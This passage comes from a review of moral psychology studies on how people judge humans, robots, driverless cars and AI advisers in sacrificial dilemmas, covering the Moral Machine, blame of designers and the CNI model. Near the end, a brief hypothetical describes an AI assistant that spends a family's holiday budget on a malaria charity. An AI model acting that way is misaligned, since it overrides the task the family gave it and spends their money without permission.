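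These ratings give some support to the view that people expect machines to make the sacrifice. Blame followed a different pattern. Ratings averaged 2.5 out of 7 for the humanoid robot, 3.1 for the man and 3.2 for the automated system. So the same people, reading the same story, treated humans and machines alike on one question and differently on two others. Much of the disagreement in this field would therefore remain even if every researcher used the same dilemma.

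The other experiment used the version of the mine story in which the train slows down because it hits the single miner. Scheutz and Malle found no difference between the man and the robot in either blame or wrongness. Across both agents, 36% of participants called it wrong to divert the train and 16% called it wrong not to. In the 2015 experiment, by contrast, people had condemned the man far more often than the robot for diverting the train. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people may hold humans and robots to the same standard when a killing is a means to an end.

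This change in the story may not have made the difference. People usually object more to killing someone as a means, but 36% condemned the sacrifice, only slightly more than the roughly 30% who did so in 2015. Many participants may not have noticed the change. Scheutz and Malle also concede that the 2015 story was ambiguous, so some of its readers may have thought the man was using the miner's body to stop the train while the robot was merely diverting it.

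Neither experiment found that using a person as a means leads people to set different norms for humans and machines. So if Chu and Liu's footbridge result is correct, the push is the more likely cause. People may think something is wrong with a man who could bring himself to push a stranger off a bridge, but not worry in the same way about a robot that does it. Researchers could test this by asking people to judge a human and a robot in two versions of the dilemma, one where they push the man and one where they open a trapdoor under him.

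### Eight dilemmas instead of one

Most of these experiments use one or two stories, so details of the wording can easily affect the result. *Artificial Morality* (Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues, 2024) reduced this risk by using eight dilemmas. In one online study, 491 people judged humans and artificial agents in four life-and-death dilemmas. In another, 490 people judged them in four dilemmas where the harm was serious but not fatal.

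On average, participants blamed the humans more than the artificial agents, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found in their first experiment. But the participants also trusted the humans more, so low blame does not show that people are comfortable with a machine making the decision.

The best predictor of both blame and trust was whether participants agreed with the agent's choice, whatever kind of agent it was. For a developer worried about public anger, this suggests that what a machine does matters more than whether a machine did it. Participants also gave more blame and less trust to agents that acted than to agents that did not.

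The averages may not show differences among participants. In the life-and-death dilemmas, women were less willing to endorse a harmful act for the greater good when the agent was human, and more willing when it was artificial. With the same dilemma, a sample with more women could therefore produce a larger gap between humans and machines than a sample with more men.

### What people want a driverless car to do

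Most research on machines that choose between lives is about driverless cars. In these dilemmas, unlike in the mine dilemma, one of the people at risk may own the car. The manufacturer also has to decide in advance what the car will do, so a survey about cars is closer to a real design decision than a survey about repair robots is.

In studies of nearly 2,000 people, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that what people think is right for a car differs from what they would buy. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, participants thought a car should value the lives of its occupants and pedestrians equally, but would prefer to buy one that put the occupants first. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2016 paper from this research found that people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride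 in cars that protect their passengers at all costs.

A manufacturer that wants to follow the public's preference therefore has to decide which preference counts, because some people won't buy the kind of car they approve of. The preference for protecting one's own passengers isn't clearly a moral norm, since a buyer can want a car that favours her family without thinking that cars ought to do so.

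#### The Moral Machine

The largest survey is the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018 that collected millions of choices from around the world. Users saw pairs of accidents and chose which one a self-driving car should cause if it could not avoid both. The accidents differed in up to nine ways, including how many people would die, how old they were and whether they were crossing the road legally. The researchers estimated how much each difference affected the choices.

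Users strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. They only weakly preferred that the car stay on course rather than swerve. This suggests that they cared more about the number of deaths than about whether the car acted or did nothing, as a consequentialist would recommend.

Other preferences are harder to classify. Saving people who obey the law resembles saving the innocent fisherman in the boat experiments, and it means more people die if the law-abiding group is smaller. Saving the young fits a consequentialism that counts years of life, because a child usually has more years left.

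#### Adding a third option

The Moral Machine gave users no way to say that a feature should be ignored. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this made people look more willing to discriminate than they are. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some had to choose which of two groups a car should save, while the others could also answer that the car should treat both equally.

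When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues noted in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. The preference for saving more people therefore held when equal treatment was an option, although most of the other preferences did not.

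Awad and colleagues, who had run the Moral Machine, objected to the wording. The first two options were to kill one group and save the other, while the third did not mention killing. They pointed out that the third option could just as accurately be worded "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and that fewer people would then choose it.

Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study of 843 people, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues observed that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On lawfulness, 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

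In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that ignored age, gender and status to one that took them into account. This is strong evidence against programming cars to consider these traits. The study adds no evidence on whether cars should minimise deaths, because both cars gave weight to the number of people saved.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data. After making their choices, Moral Machine users could set a slider for each feature to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning not at all. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, as Bigman and Gray would expect, but not for age, lawfulness or the number of lives. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. But the pattern was similar among users who had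 moved that slider.

The two methods therefore give the same answer about numbers but different answers about age. Suppose a car has to hit either an 8-year-old or an 80-year-old. A consequentialist who counts years of life would want it to spare the child, as the Moral Machine's users did. But about 80% of the participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted the car to treat the two equally. A developer who defers to the public therefore gives up nothing by following the Moral Machine result, but gives up the decades of life the child would usually have had ahead of her by following Bigman and Gray's.

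Even the answer "equally" is unclear. Paulo and Bigman argue that people can understand equal treatment in different ways. If a car has to hit either one person or five, treating everyone equally might mean counting each life once, so that the car saves the five. It might also mean giving each person the same chance of survival, so that the car picks a group at random. Most consequentialists want the first, and the second would kill two more people on average.

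### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

A survey that asks only about self-driving cars can't show whether people hold them to different norms from human drivers. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023) cites four earlier studies in which people wanted humans and machines to make similar choices in road accidents. Its experiments tested whether people also judge those choices the same way after an accident.

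Participants saw sketches of a vehicle that could no longer brake or swerve out of danger. It either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit one, two or five pedestrians, killing them instead. Some participants read that a person was driving and others that the vehicle was autonomous. They rated each choice from 1 ("very reprehensible") to 6 ("very justifiable"). As in the boat story, neither option was to do nothing.

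In the first experiment, 360 people rated the human driver 3.64 on average and the autonomous vehicle 3.18. In the second, 755 people rated them 3.39 and 2.86. Participants rated the vehicle lower than the human driver whether it killed its occupant or the pedestrians.

The design is also a good test of the 2015 claim that people expect machines in particular to sacrifice one person to save several. If they do, the number of pedestrians should affect ratings of the autonomous vehicle more than ratings of the driver. The table shows how participants rated the choice to hit the obstacle and kill the person inside the vehicle.

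| Experiment and agent | One pedestrian saved | Five pedestrians saved | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, human driver | 4.34 | 4.79 | 0.45 |
| First, autonomous vehicle | 3.51 | 4.30 | 0.79 |
| Second, human driver | 3.79 | 4.18 | 0.39 |
| Second, autonomous vehicle | 3.24 | 3.71 | 0.47 |

In the first experiment, the number of lives saved affected ratings of the car more than ratings of the driver, as the claim predicts. But Mayer and colleagues point out that the driver was already rated highly for saving only one pedestrian, which left less room for an increase. In the larger second experiment, the number of lives had about the same effect on ratings of both, with no significant interaction. People wanted both the driver and the car to save more lives, but they thought less of the car than of the driver whichever choice it made.

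The driver and the car face slightly different choices, because a driver who hits the obstacle gives up his own life, while a car that hits it kills its passenger. People might admire the driver's self-sacrifice and see the car as betraying the person it should protect. The first experiment fits this idea, since the car's rating was 0.65 points below the driver's when the person inside died and only 0.26 points below when pedestrians died. In the second experiment, though, the gap was about half a point in both cases, so self-sacrifice probably doesn't explain why people are harsher on the car.

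Participants also thought the person inside should bear the risk when the numbers were equal. With one pedestrian on the road, they rated hitting the obstacle above hitting the pedestrian for both the driver and the car. People want something different from their own car, which suggests that they judge a stranger's crash by a different standard.

Mayer and colleagues then made the car seem more human by telling a third group in the second experiment that an intelligent driving system called "Alina" controlled it. Ratings for Alina averaged 3.11, about halfway between the ratings for the ordinary autonomous vehicle and the driver. If a name can remove nearly half of the gap, the gap probably doesn't reflect a firm belief that cars and drivers have different duties.

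#### Crashes without a choice

People also judge machines more harshly for crashes in which nobody chooses between lives. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 259 people in China about a delivery vehicle that swerves to avoid a car changing lanes, loses control and kills a pedestrian. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated blame at 6.73 when the vehicle was driving itself and 5.24 when a person was driving. They also rated the machine 0.74 points higher than the human driver as a cause of the death.

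The comparison is not quite even, because participants who read about the machine rated the automated driving system and its manufacturer together. Some of the difference may be blame for the manufacturer, since a company that designed a vehicle may deserve blame that an unlucky driver does not.

An earlier experiment by Liu and Du, which Chu and colleagues reanalysed, found a smaller difference. In China, 325 people read about a partly automated vehicle that killed a pedestrian. They gave 7.92 points of blame when the automated system caused the crash and 7.42 when the human driver did. Liu and Du thought that people blame machines more because crashes caused by machines upset them more. But people who read the delivery story blamed the machine more even though the two crashes upset them equally.

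Chu and colleagues call the extra blame a bias, but they allow that it may be reasonable. People might be sceptical of an unfamiliar technology, hold advanced machines to a higher standard than human drivers, or want to put pressure on manufacturers to improve. These are reasons to demand safer cars, but they don't imply that a car should choose differently from a driver when it has to hit someone. People are angrier at the car even when it has no moral choice to make, so a manufacturer can't reduce public anger after a crash just by programming the car with the moral rules that people apply to drivers.

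### The comparisons side by side

Results differ partly because of the dilemma, but at least as much because of the question researchers ask. When asked what an agent should do, people mostly give the same answer for humans and machines, with the footbridge dilemma as the main exception. Differences are more common when people judge a choice or a crash afterwards, but they favour the human in some studies and the machine in others. The table lists the direct comparisons, starting with those about what the agent should do.

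| Study | Scenario | Question | Direction of difference | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Liu | Switch | Should it act? | Similar for both | – |
| Chu and Liu | Footbridge | Should it act? | Fewer say yes for the human | – |
| Hristova and Grinberg | Button, side effect or means | Should it act? | None detected | 4 to 5 percentage points |
| Hristova and Grinberg | Button, side effect or means | Blame | Humanoid robot blamed less than the man | 0.6 on a 7-point scale |
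| Zhang and colleagues, first experiment | Switch | Blame | AI blamed more | 12.3 out of 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues, third experiment | Switch | Permissibility | AI's choice less permissible, mainly for not acting | 8.6 out of 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues, second experiment | Footbridge | Blame | None detected | 0.3 out of 100 |
| Scheutz and Malle | Mine, death as a means | Blame | None detected | – |
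| Armbruster and colleagues | Eight dilemmas, lethal and non-lethal | Blame | Human blamed more | – |
| Mayer and colleagues | Car, occupant or pedestrians | How justifiable | Car's choice less justifiable | 0.46 and 0.53 on a 6-point scale |
| Chu and colleagues | Delivery vehicle, bad luck | Blame | Machine and manufacturer blamed more | 1.5 on a 10-point scale |

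## How the answer changes with who is judged: the machine, its designers or an adviser

In most of these experiments, participants read about a robot at a switch but not about its makers, who decide in advance how it will behave in an emergency. When Chen and Xie mentioned the makers in the mine story, support for sacrificing the single miner fell.

### Mentioning the engineers

Chen and Xie's figures for the repairman and the robot come from two of their four versions of the story. In the other two, the company's engineers have programmed the robot, and participants judged the robot in one version and the engineers in the other. Those judging the engineers said whether it was permissible for them to program the robot to direct the train toward the single miner, and whether they should. About 250 people read each version.

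| Who participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, engineers not mentioned | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Taken together, the four versions differ significantly on both questions, but only some of the individual differences are significant. The next table gives them in percentage points.

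| Comparison | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed robot minus robot | −9.2 (p = .029) | −10.4 (p = .008) |
| Engineers minus robot | −8.1 (p = .053) | −13.4 (p = .001) |
| Programmed robot minus repairman | −9.3 (p = .027) | −4.8 (p = .233) |
| Engineers minus repairman | −8.2 (p = .050) | −7.8 (p = .058) |

The best-supported difference, 13.4 points, is between what the engineers should program and what the robot should do when nobody mentions engineers. Of the ten tests here, including the two that compare the repairman with the robot, only this one has a p-value below .005, the threshold under a strict correction for running ten tests.

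Chen and Xie also conclude that people hold designers to stricter rules than they hold a human at the scene. The evidence for this is weaker because it consists of two differences of about 8 points, both on the edge of statistical significance. The differences may well be real, but a second experiment of the same size could easily miss them.

Participants gave almost the same answers about the programmed robot and the engineers, within about 3 points on both questions. So the fall in support seems to come from the reminder that people designed the robot, and it hardly matters whether participants then judge the robot or its designers. This makes it hard to establish what the public expects of robots, because the answer depends on whether the story mentions that people designed the robot, which is true of all robots. The reminder probably didn't work by telling participants something new,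 since those who knew more about AI did not respond detectably differently from those who knew less.

Most people in every version still favoured the sacrifice, so a developer who followed the majority would build a robot that diverts the train, whichever version they had used. The wording would matter more where opinion is closely divided. Japanese participants in the chute experiment, for example, were evenly split on whether the robot was permitted to make the sacrifice. If mentioning engineers lowered support in Japan by 9 points, as it did in the United States, a clear majority there would oppose the sacrifice.

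### Three targets for alignment

Chen and Xie use these results to distinguish three sets of norms that developers could try to build into an AI system: those for a human in the situation, those for an AI system in the same situation, and those for a designer deciding how to program the system. Earlier research, including the work on value forks, compared only the first two.

Choosing among the norms for humans, machines and designers is arguably a moral decision that no technical method can settle. The norms for humans are familiar, but they may ignore relevant differences, such as a machine's lack of emotion or its greater capacity to process information. To use norms for machines, someone must first work out what they are. The norms for designers apply to the decision that a developer faces.

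A developer who wants to avoid a public backlash has a practical reason to prefer the norms for designers. Chen and Xie warn that people may object to a machine's behaviour once they learn that someone deliberately programmed it, even if they would have accepted the same behaviour from a machine that seemed to act by itself. After a fatal accident, journalists and lawyers would soon ask who had programmed the robot.

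### A standing rule or a task for humans

Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the fall in support. One is that programming turns a tragic exception into a rule, because the engineers commit the robot to killing one person in every similar case, while the repairman decides only a single case.

Someone could object to such a rule on principle, or because the robot might apply it by mistake. Suppose the robot sometimes diverts a train that would have stopped safely by itself. A justified diversion saves four people and kills one, a net gain of three lives, while a mistaken one kills one person and saves nobody. If a share p of the diversions is justified, the average gain is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 lives, which is positive when p is above one quarter. So if the only alternative were never to divert, a consequentialist who counts only lives would accept the rule unless they expected more than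 three quarters of the diversions to be mistakes.

The other explanation is that people object to giving a machine the task at all. Chen and Xie looked for this objection in participants' written reasons, which they sorted with the help of a language model. One participant wrote about the robot that "someone will die, but it should not be its choice".

| Who participants judged | Machines should not make this decision | Killing is worse than letting die |
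|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 0% | 14.2% |
| Robot, engineers not mentioned | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 12.4% | 7.2% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 5.6% | 12.0% |

The objection to machines deciding was most common for the programmed robot, so it may explain part of the fall in support there. It can't easily explain why support for diverting the train was lowest for the engineers, because the objection was rarer for them than for the robot alone. Participants who judged the engineers wrote more often about the difference between killing and letting die, almost as often as those who judged the repairman. They may have seen the engineers as killing the miner, but that alone should have led them to judge the engineers much like the repairman, whom more participants wanted to act. The standing rule may account for the rest. These explanations are tentative, since a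 difference of 5 points is only about a dozen people.

The story also left open whether the engineers had written an explicit instruction or trained the robot on data. People may hold an engineer more responsible for an instruction to kill one miner than for learned behaviour that no engineer fully controls. Developers of current AI systems rely heavily on training, so Chen and Xie's result may not apply to them.

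### Reluctance to let machines decide

The objection that a machine should not decide is much stronger in studies where participants are asked about it directly. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies, most with at least 200 people from the United States and Canada. In the first six, participants read about a human or a machine making decisions about people's lives or freedom. They rated whether it was appropriate for this agent to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores for greater acceptance.

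| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, and the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike, average of a good and a bad outcome | 3.53 | 1.90 |

The machine scored below the midpoint of the scale every time. The human and machine scores differed by 0.6 to 1.6 standard deviations, several times the typical difference in blame in the mine experiments. People may also expect machines to make worse decisions, but that can't fully explain the gap, which remained when the human and the machine made the same choice with the same good result.

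These ratings do not measure which choice participants wanted the machine to make. In the driving and parole studies, the machine made no particular decision, and in the surgery and drone studies it always chose to go ahead. Someone who gave the surgical computer a low score might have scored it just as low if it had refused to operate.

#### Minds and expertise

Bigman and Gray attribute the reluctance partly to the belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Participants who thought the decision-maker was less able to think or feel generally found it less acceptable for it to decide, and this statistically accounted for much of the gap between machines and humans. People also apply this standard to humans. In a further study, participants found it less acceptable for a colonel to decide on a drone strike when he was described as less able to reason or to feel.

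Making a machine seem to have feelings did not make it significantly more acceptable, however. Bigman and Gray played participants a recording of the surgical computer speaking either in a flat voice or in an expressive one, in which it described its emotions. Participants were not significantly more willing to let the expressive computer decide (2.43 compared with 2.29). But the expressive version raised their belief that the computer had feelings by only 0.8 points on a 5-point scale, so people might be more willing to let a machine decide if they really thought it could feel.

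Evidence of a computer's expertise had a large effect when participants chose between it and a doctor, but no detectable effect when each participant read about only one of the two. When both were right 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer was right 95% of the time, 72% did. Participants who read about only one rated a computer with 95% accuracy at 2.63 and a doctor with 75% accuracy at 2.94, although that difference was not quite significant.

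The direct choice is probably more useful to a developer, because a hospital considering such a computer would compare it with its doctors. It also gives a rough idea of how much harm people will accept to avoid using a machine. The 28% who stayed with the doctor accepted 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 decisions. Most participants would not, so for them better outcomes could outweigh the objection to machines.

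#### Whose decision it is

In all these studies, participants judged decisions that someone else had to make. Hüholt and Szech, in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave participants a real moral decision to make and let them delegate it. In two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, people delegated more often when they could delegate to an AI than when they could delegate to another person. The reluctance that Bigman and Gray measured may therefore be a poor guide to what people do when they have to decide themselves.

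People can delegate a decision and be wrong to do so. The philosophical article *Bearing the Moral Weight* argues on principle against delegating decisions about life and liberty. On this view, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own such a decision. An AI would be the wrong decision-maker even if it were accurate, unbiased and able to explain itself, so a 95% success rate would not justify delegating the decision to it.

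Other people may object to machines because of how they expect machines to decide. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that consumers think an algorithm is more likely than a human to maximise some measured outcome, and that they dislike this approach when a tradeoff is morally relevant. If that is why they object, a machine that visibly respected people's rights might be more acceptable to them, but not to someone who thinks no machine should make the decision.

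### Separating three preferences

A person who says that the robot should not divert the train could mean that the robot should not be deciding, that it should leave the train on its course, or that engineers should not build a machine that would kill one person to save others. A developer would respond differently to each.

A survey with only two answers may count people who think no machine should decide as opponents of the sacrifice. They want a human to decide, but if the company installs the robot anyway, they have no obvious reason to prefer that it let the four miners die. In the version with the programmed robot, 31.7% of Chen and Xie's participants said that it should not divert the train, and 12.4% of all participants wrote that a machine should not make this decision. If everyone who wrote this also answered "should not", they would make up nearly two-fifths of the apparent opponents.

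Someone who wants the robot to leave the train on its course accepts that the robot decides, and applies a deontological norm to its choice. This preference matters most for working out how consequentialist the public wants machines to be.

People's preferences about what the makers should do are harder to satisfy. People may feel that a robot at the switch should save the four miners, and still be disturbed by an engineer writing an instruction for it to kill the fifth. But if the engineers leave the instruction out, their robot will let four people die. They can avoid both problems only by having the robot hand the decision to a person, which takes time, or by not putting it at the switch.

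Researchers could separate these preferences by asking the same participants whether a machine should have the job at all, what it should do if it has the job and no person can intervene, and what its makers should build. Chen and Xie's comparison of 78.7% with 65.3% shows that groups answer differently, but not how many individuals would give conflicting answers.

### Advice from a machine

People who don't want a machine to decide may still want its help. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people whether the doctor, the computer, or the doctor advised by the computer should decide about the child's risky surgery. Of these, 64 chose the doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer. If machines are to advise people in moral dilemmas, developers have to decide what kind of advice the machines should give.

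*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,008 participants read two dilemmas. In one, killing someone was a means of saving others, for example smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding with it. In the other, the death was a side effect of saving others, for example by redirecting poisonous gas into a room with only one person in it. Participants gave their own view and then read advice from a human or AI adviser, who either endorsed the killing for the greater good or rejected it on the grounds that killing people is wrong. Human and AI advisers used the same words.

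Participants trusted the AI adviser less than the human one and blamed people more for following the AI's advice. They placed less trust in advisers who endorsed the killing when the death was a means, but more when it was a side effect. This matches their own opinions, since 70.3% favoured the sacrifice when the death was a side effect and only 42.3% did when it was a means.

Myers and Everett then controlled for how much each participant agreed with the advice. Participants still trusted advisers less if they endorsed the killing, but the standardised effect was small, at 0.09, compared with 0.48 or 0.58 for agreement, depending on the dilemma. Much of the distrust of utilitarian advisers in this experiment therefore seems to come from disagreement with their advice, whether the adviser is a person or a machine.

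#### Helping strangers

In the second experiment, 1,030 participants each read two dilemmas with advice, one about killing someone as a means to an end and one about whom to help. In one dilemma about whom to help, a man can donate to a charity that would save many children abroad from malaria, or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Only 21.9% favoured the option that does the most good overall. Across both kinds of dilemma, the content of the advice affected trust more (0.42) than whether the adviser was a human or an AI (0.29).

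The distrust of utilitarian advice about whom to help disappeared after controlling for whether people agreed with the advice. Some distrust of utilitarian advice about killing remained, and it was stronger for the human adviser than for the AI. This resembles the 2015 finding that people were more lenient towards a robot that sacrificed someone. Myers and Everett suggest that AI advisers could usefully raise options that a human would hesitate to mention for fear of looking callous.

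#### What people expect and what they trust

Participants in the second experiment were also more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. Myers and Everett tested more directly whether people expect AIs to be more utilitarian by hiding which advisers were human. In their last experiment, 377 people read about a man who can stop a bomb only by killing a colleague. Four advisers said whether he should do it if it would save 5 people and if it would save about 1,000. One always endorsed the killing, one always rejected it, one endorsed it only for the larger number, and one changed its advice for no good reason when the man in the story was replaced by a woman.

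Participants learned that at least one adviser was an AI and guessed which one was most likely to be. Almost half (48.5%) picked the adviser who always endorsed the killing, about twice the share expected from random guessing. But they most trusted the adviser who always rejected it.

So these participants expected a machine to be utilitarian but did not want it to be. Studies of what people expect are therefore poor evidence that the public wants machines to sacrifice one person to save several. The expectation may instead help explain why people are reluctant to let machines decide, as Dietvorst and Bartels also suggest.

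#### Advice in the mine

If people judge machines and humans differently, it is unclear whether a machine that advises a human should recommend what people would want a machine to do or what they would blame the human least for doing. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) studied this in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, using the mine story. The repairman asks a human or robot assistant whether to divert the train. The researchers kept about 300 of the 555 participants. They excluded those who rejected the robot as a target of blame, thought that giving advice was not blameworthy, or split the blame between the assistant and the repairman.

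| Assistant and advice | Blame (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Human, divert the train | 3.3 |
| Robot, divert the train | 4.2 |
| Human, do not divert it | 3.4 |
| Robot, do not divert it | 5.3 |

Participants blamed the robot more than the human for recommending inaction. Earlier studies found the same pattern for robots that fail to act. The evidence that participants blamed the robot more for one recommendation than for the other was inconclusive.

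The results for trust were clearer. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants rated their trust in assistants who recommended diverting the train at 4.7 and in those who recommended against it at 3.9. They preferred the advice to divert whether it came from the human or the robot. They also saw a robot that recommended the sacrifice as more capable and reliable than a human who did. Starr and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to trust a robot should have it advise in favour of the common good. The repairman might be blamed for following that advice, since in several of the mine experiments people blamed a man more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone.

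This seems consistent with Myers and Everett's findings, even though their title says that people distrust utilitarian advisers. The death in the mine is a side effect, and they found more trust in utilitarian advisers in dilemmas of that kind. A designer who followed both studies would have the machine recommend diverting the train and advise against smothering the baby, much as a person who accepts the doctrine of double effect would.

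#### Persuasive advice

Real AI systems explain their advice, often at length, whereas Myers and Everett gave every adviser the same short justifications. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) compared justifications written by language models and by people. In dilemmas such as the trolley problem, participants preferred the models' justifications, even though the models were much more utilitarian than people. When little was at stake, they preferred the human ones. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes a similar result for a wider range of moral questions, in a study where 286 US adults compared answers from GPT-4 and from people. A well-argued case for the sacrifice may therefore persuade some people who distrust an adviser that merely asserts it.

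Advice from a machine can still influence people who have little trust in it. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff gave participants advice with explanations on nine sacrificial dilemmas and found that it changed their decisions about as much when it came from an AI as when it came from a human. If developers base a machine's advice on public opinion, the advice may therefore change that opinion.

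## Whether these experiments measure consequentialism

Most participants say that a robot should divert the train, sacrificing one person to save several. Researchers call this the "utilitarian choice", but people can favour it for reasons that have little to do with consequentialism. The standard dilemmas don't show which reasons participants have, so these responses don't establish that the public wants consequentialist machines.

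### Approving of a sacrifice without being a utilitarian

Kahane (2015) argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that approving of a sacrifice in a trolley dilemma is weak evidence of a utilitarian outlook. Ordinary morality includes a duty to help others and treats saving many people as better than saving few. Most of its rules also have exceptions. For example, most people think lying is wrong, but very few think it is wrong to lie to prevent a murder. Similarly, someone can accept the rule against killing and still think that saving four lives outweighs it in an emergency.

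Utilitarianism demands much more than this. It requires people always to produce the greatest total welfare, and to give everyone's welfare equal weight. A utilitarian who sees no other consequences should be willing to sacrifice 50 people to save 51. Kahane doubts that more than a handful of people would agree. He also notes that most people who approve of sacrificing one person to save five seem to think it is only permitted, whereas a utilitarian thinks it is required.

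A utilitarian also rejects every moral rule that prevents greater welfare. Kahane cites evidence that people who set aside the rule against killing in these dilemmas are no more likely than others to set aside rules about lying. Few participants approve of every sacrifice they read about. Participants seem to weigh the rule against killing case by case, which a utilitarian would have no reason to do.

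Some robot experiments partly avoid the problem about permission. Chen and Xie, for instance, asked what the robot should do as well as what was permissible. But people might also say that the robot should divert the train because they believe there is a duty to rescue people in an emergency. Most robot experiments trade one life for four or five, so researchers could learn more by changing the numbers. If people also said that a robot should kill three miners to save four, ordinary morality would be a much less convincing explanation of their answers. If they didn't, a developer who programmed the robot to minimise deaths would have misunderstood what they wanted.

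### Accepting harm and caring about everyone

Everett and Kahane (2020) argue in *Switching tracks?* that sacrificial dilemmas capture only one of the conflicts between utilitarianism and common sense. They distinguish two parts of a utilitarian outlook: accepting instrumental harm (being willing to harm some people for the greater good) and impartial beneficence (caring equally about everyone's welfare, including that of distant strangers).

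A person can approve of sacrificing someone to save others without having impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Kahane, Everett and colleagues, in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, compared people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas with their views on issues such as giving money to people in poor countries and putting family or compatriots first. People who approved of the sacrifices were no more impartial than others, and were less impartial on some measures. People with more psychopathic traits also tend to approve of sacrifices more often, probably because they care less about causing harm.

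A reply, *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, defends the opposite view. It relies partly on process dissociation, which adds dilemmas in which the harm does not serve the greater good, so that researchers can separate concern for outcomes from indifference to harm. In an exchange with Kahane in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway defends the dilemmas as a way of studying the psychology of moral judgment, but agrees with Kahane that they can't show whether ordinary people are utilitarians or deontologists.

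People could therefore want machines to be utilitarian about instrumental harm but not about impartial beneficence. Suppose a family asks an AI assistant to book a holiday for £2,000, and the assistant gives the money to a malaria charity because it will do more good there. The family will probably object to this impartiality, even if they think that a robot should divert the train.

Most of the robot experiments concern only instrumental harm. The few results on impartiality suggest that people don't want much of it. They prefer to ride in cars that protect their passengers, and only about a fifth of Myers and Everett's participants preferred the malaria charity to a guide dog for a child at the local school.

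### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

Even as a test of instrumental harm, the standard dilemma is flawed because the option with the best consequences both breaks a rule and requires the agent to act. A person who rejects that option may be following the rule or may just be reluctant to act.

Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017) to separate these possibilities. The model has three parameters, each between 0 and 1:

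- C is sensitivity to consequences, meaning how often people's answers depend on whether the benefits of acting exceed the costs.
- N is sensitivity to moral norms, meaning how often their answers follow a norm that forbids or requires the act.
- I is a general preference for inaction. A value above 0.5 means that people lean towards doing nothing, and a value below 0.5 means that they lean towards acting.

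*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) illustrates the model with a dilemma faced by a hospital director in a developing country. A foreign student at the hospital has a contagious virus that kills children and elderly people. A drug would stop the virus from spreading, but the student has an immune deficiency and would die of the side effects. The director must decide whether to give her the drug.

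The model treats the answer as if it came from up to three steps. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences, and the person approves of giving the drug because it saves more lives than it takes. If the consequences don't settle the answer, the norm against killing settles it with probability N, and the person disapproves. If neither settles it, the person disapproves with probability I and otherwise approves.

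A person can therefore come to approve in two ways. Either the consequences settle the answer, or neither the consequences nor the norm does and the person leans towards action. Adding the two probabilities gives:

P(approve) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

An ordinary trolley experiment measures only the approval rate. That rate depends on people's sensitivity to consequences (C), their sensitivity to moral norms (N) and their general preference for inaction (I), and very different values of the three can produce the same rate.

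#### A worked example

Suppose 40% of people approve when the director is human and 52% approve when the director is an AI system. The 40% fits C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5, since the formula then gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40. These numbers are invented, but the 12-point gap is about as large as the one between the repairman and the robot in Malle and colleagues' first experiment in 2015.

At least three changes could each explain the increase:

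- People give consequences more weight when they judge the AI, so C rises to 0.36. Approval is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.52.
- They give moral norms less weight, so N falls to 0.2. Approval is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52.
- They think it is the AI's job to intervene, so I falls to 0.2. Approval is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.52.

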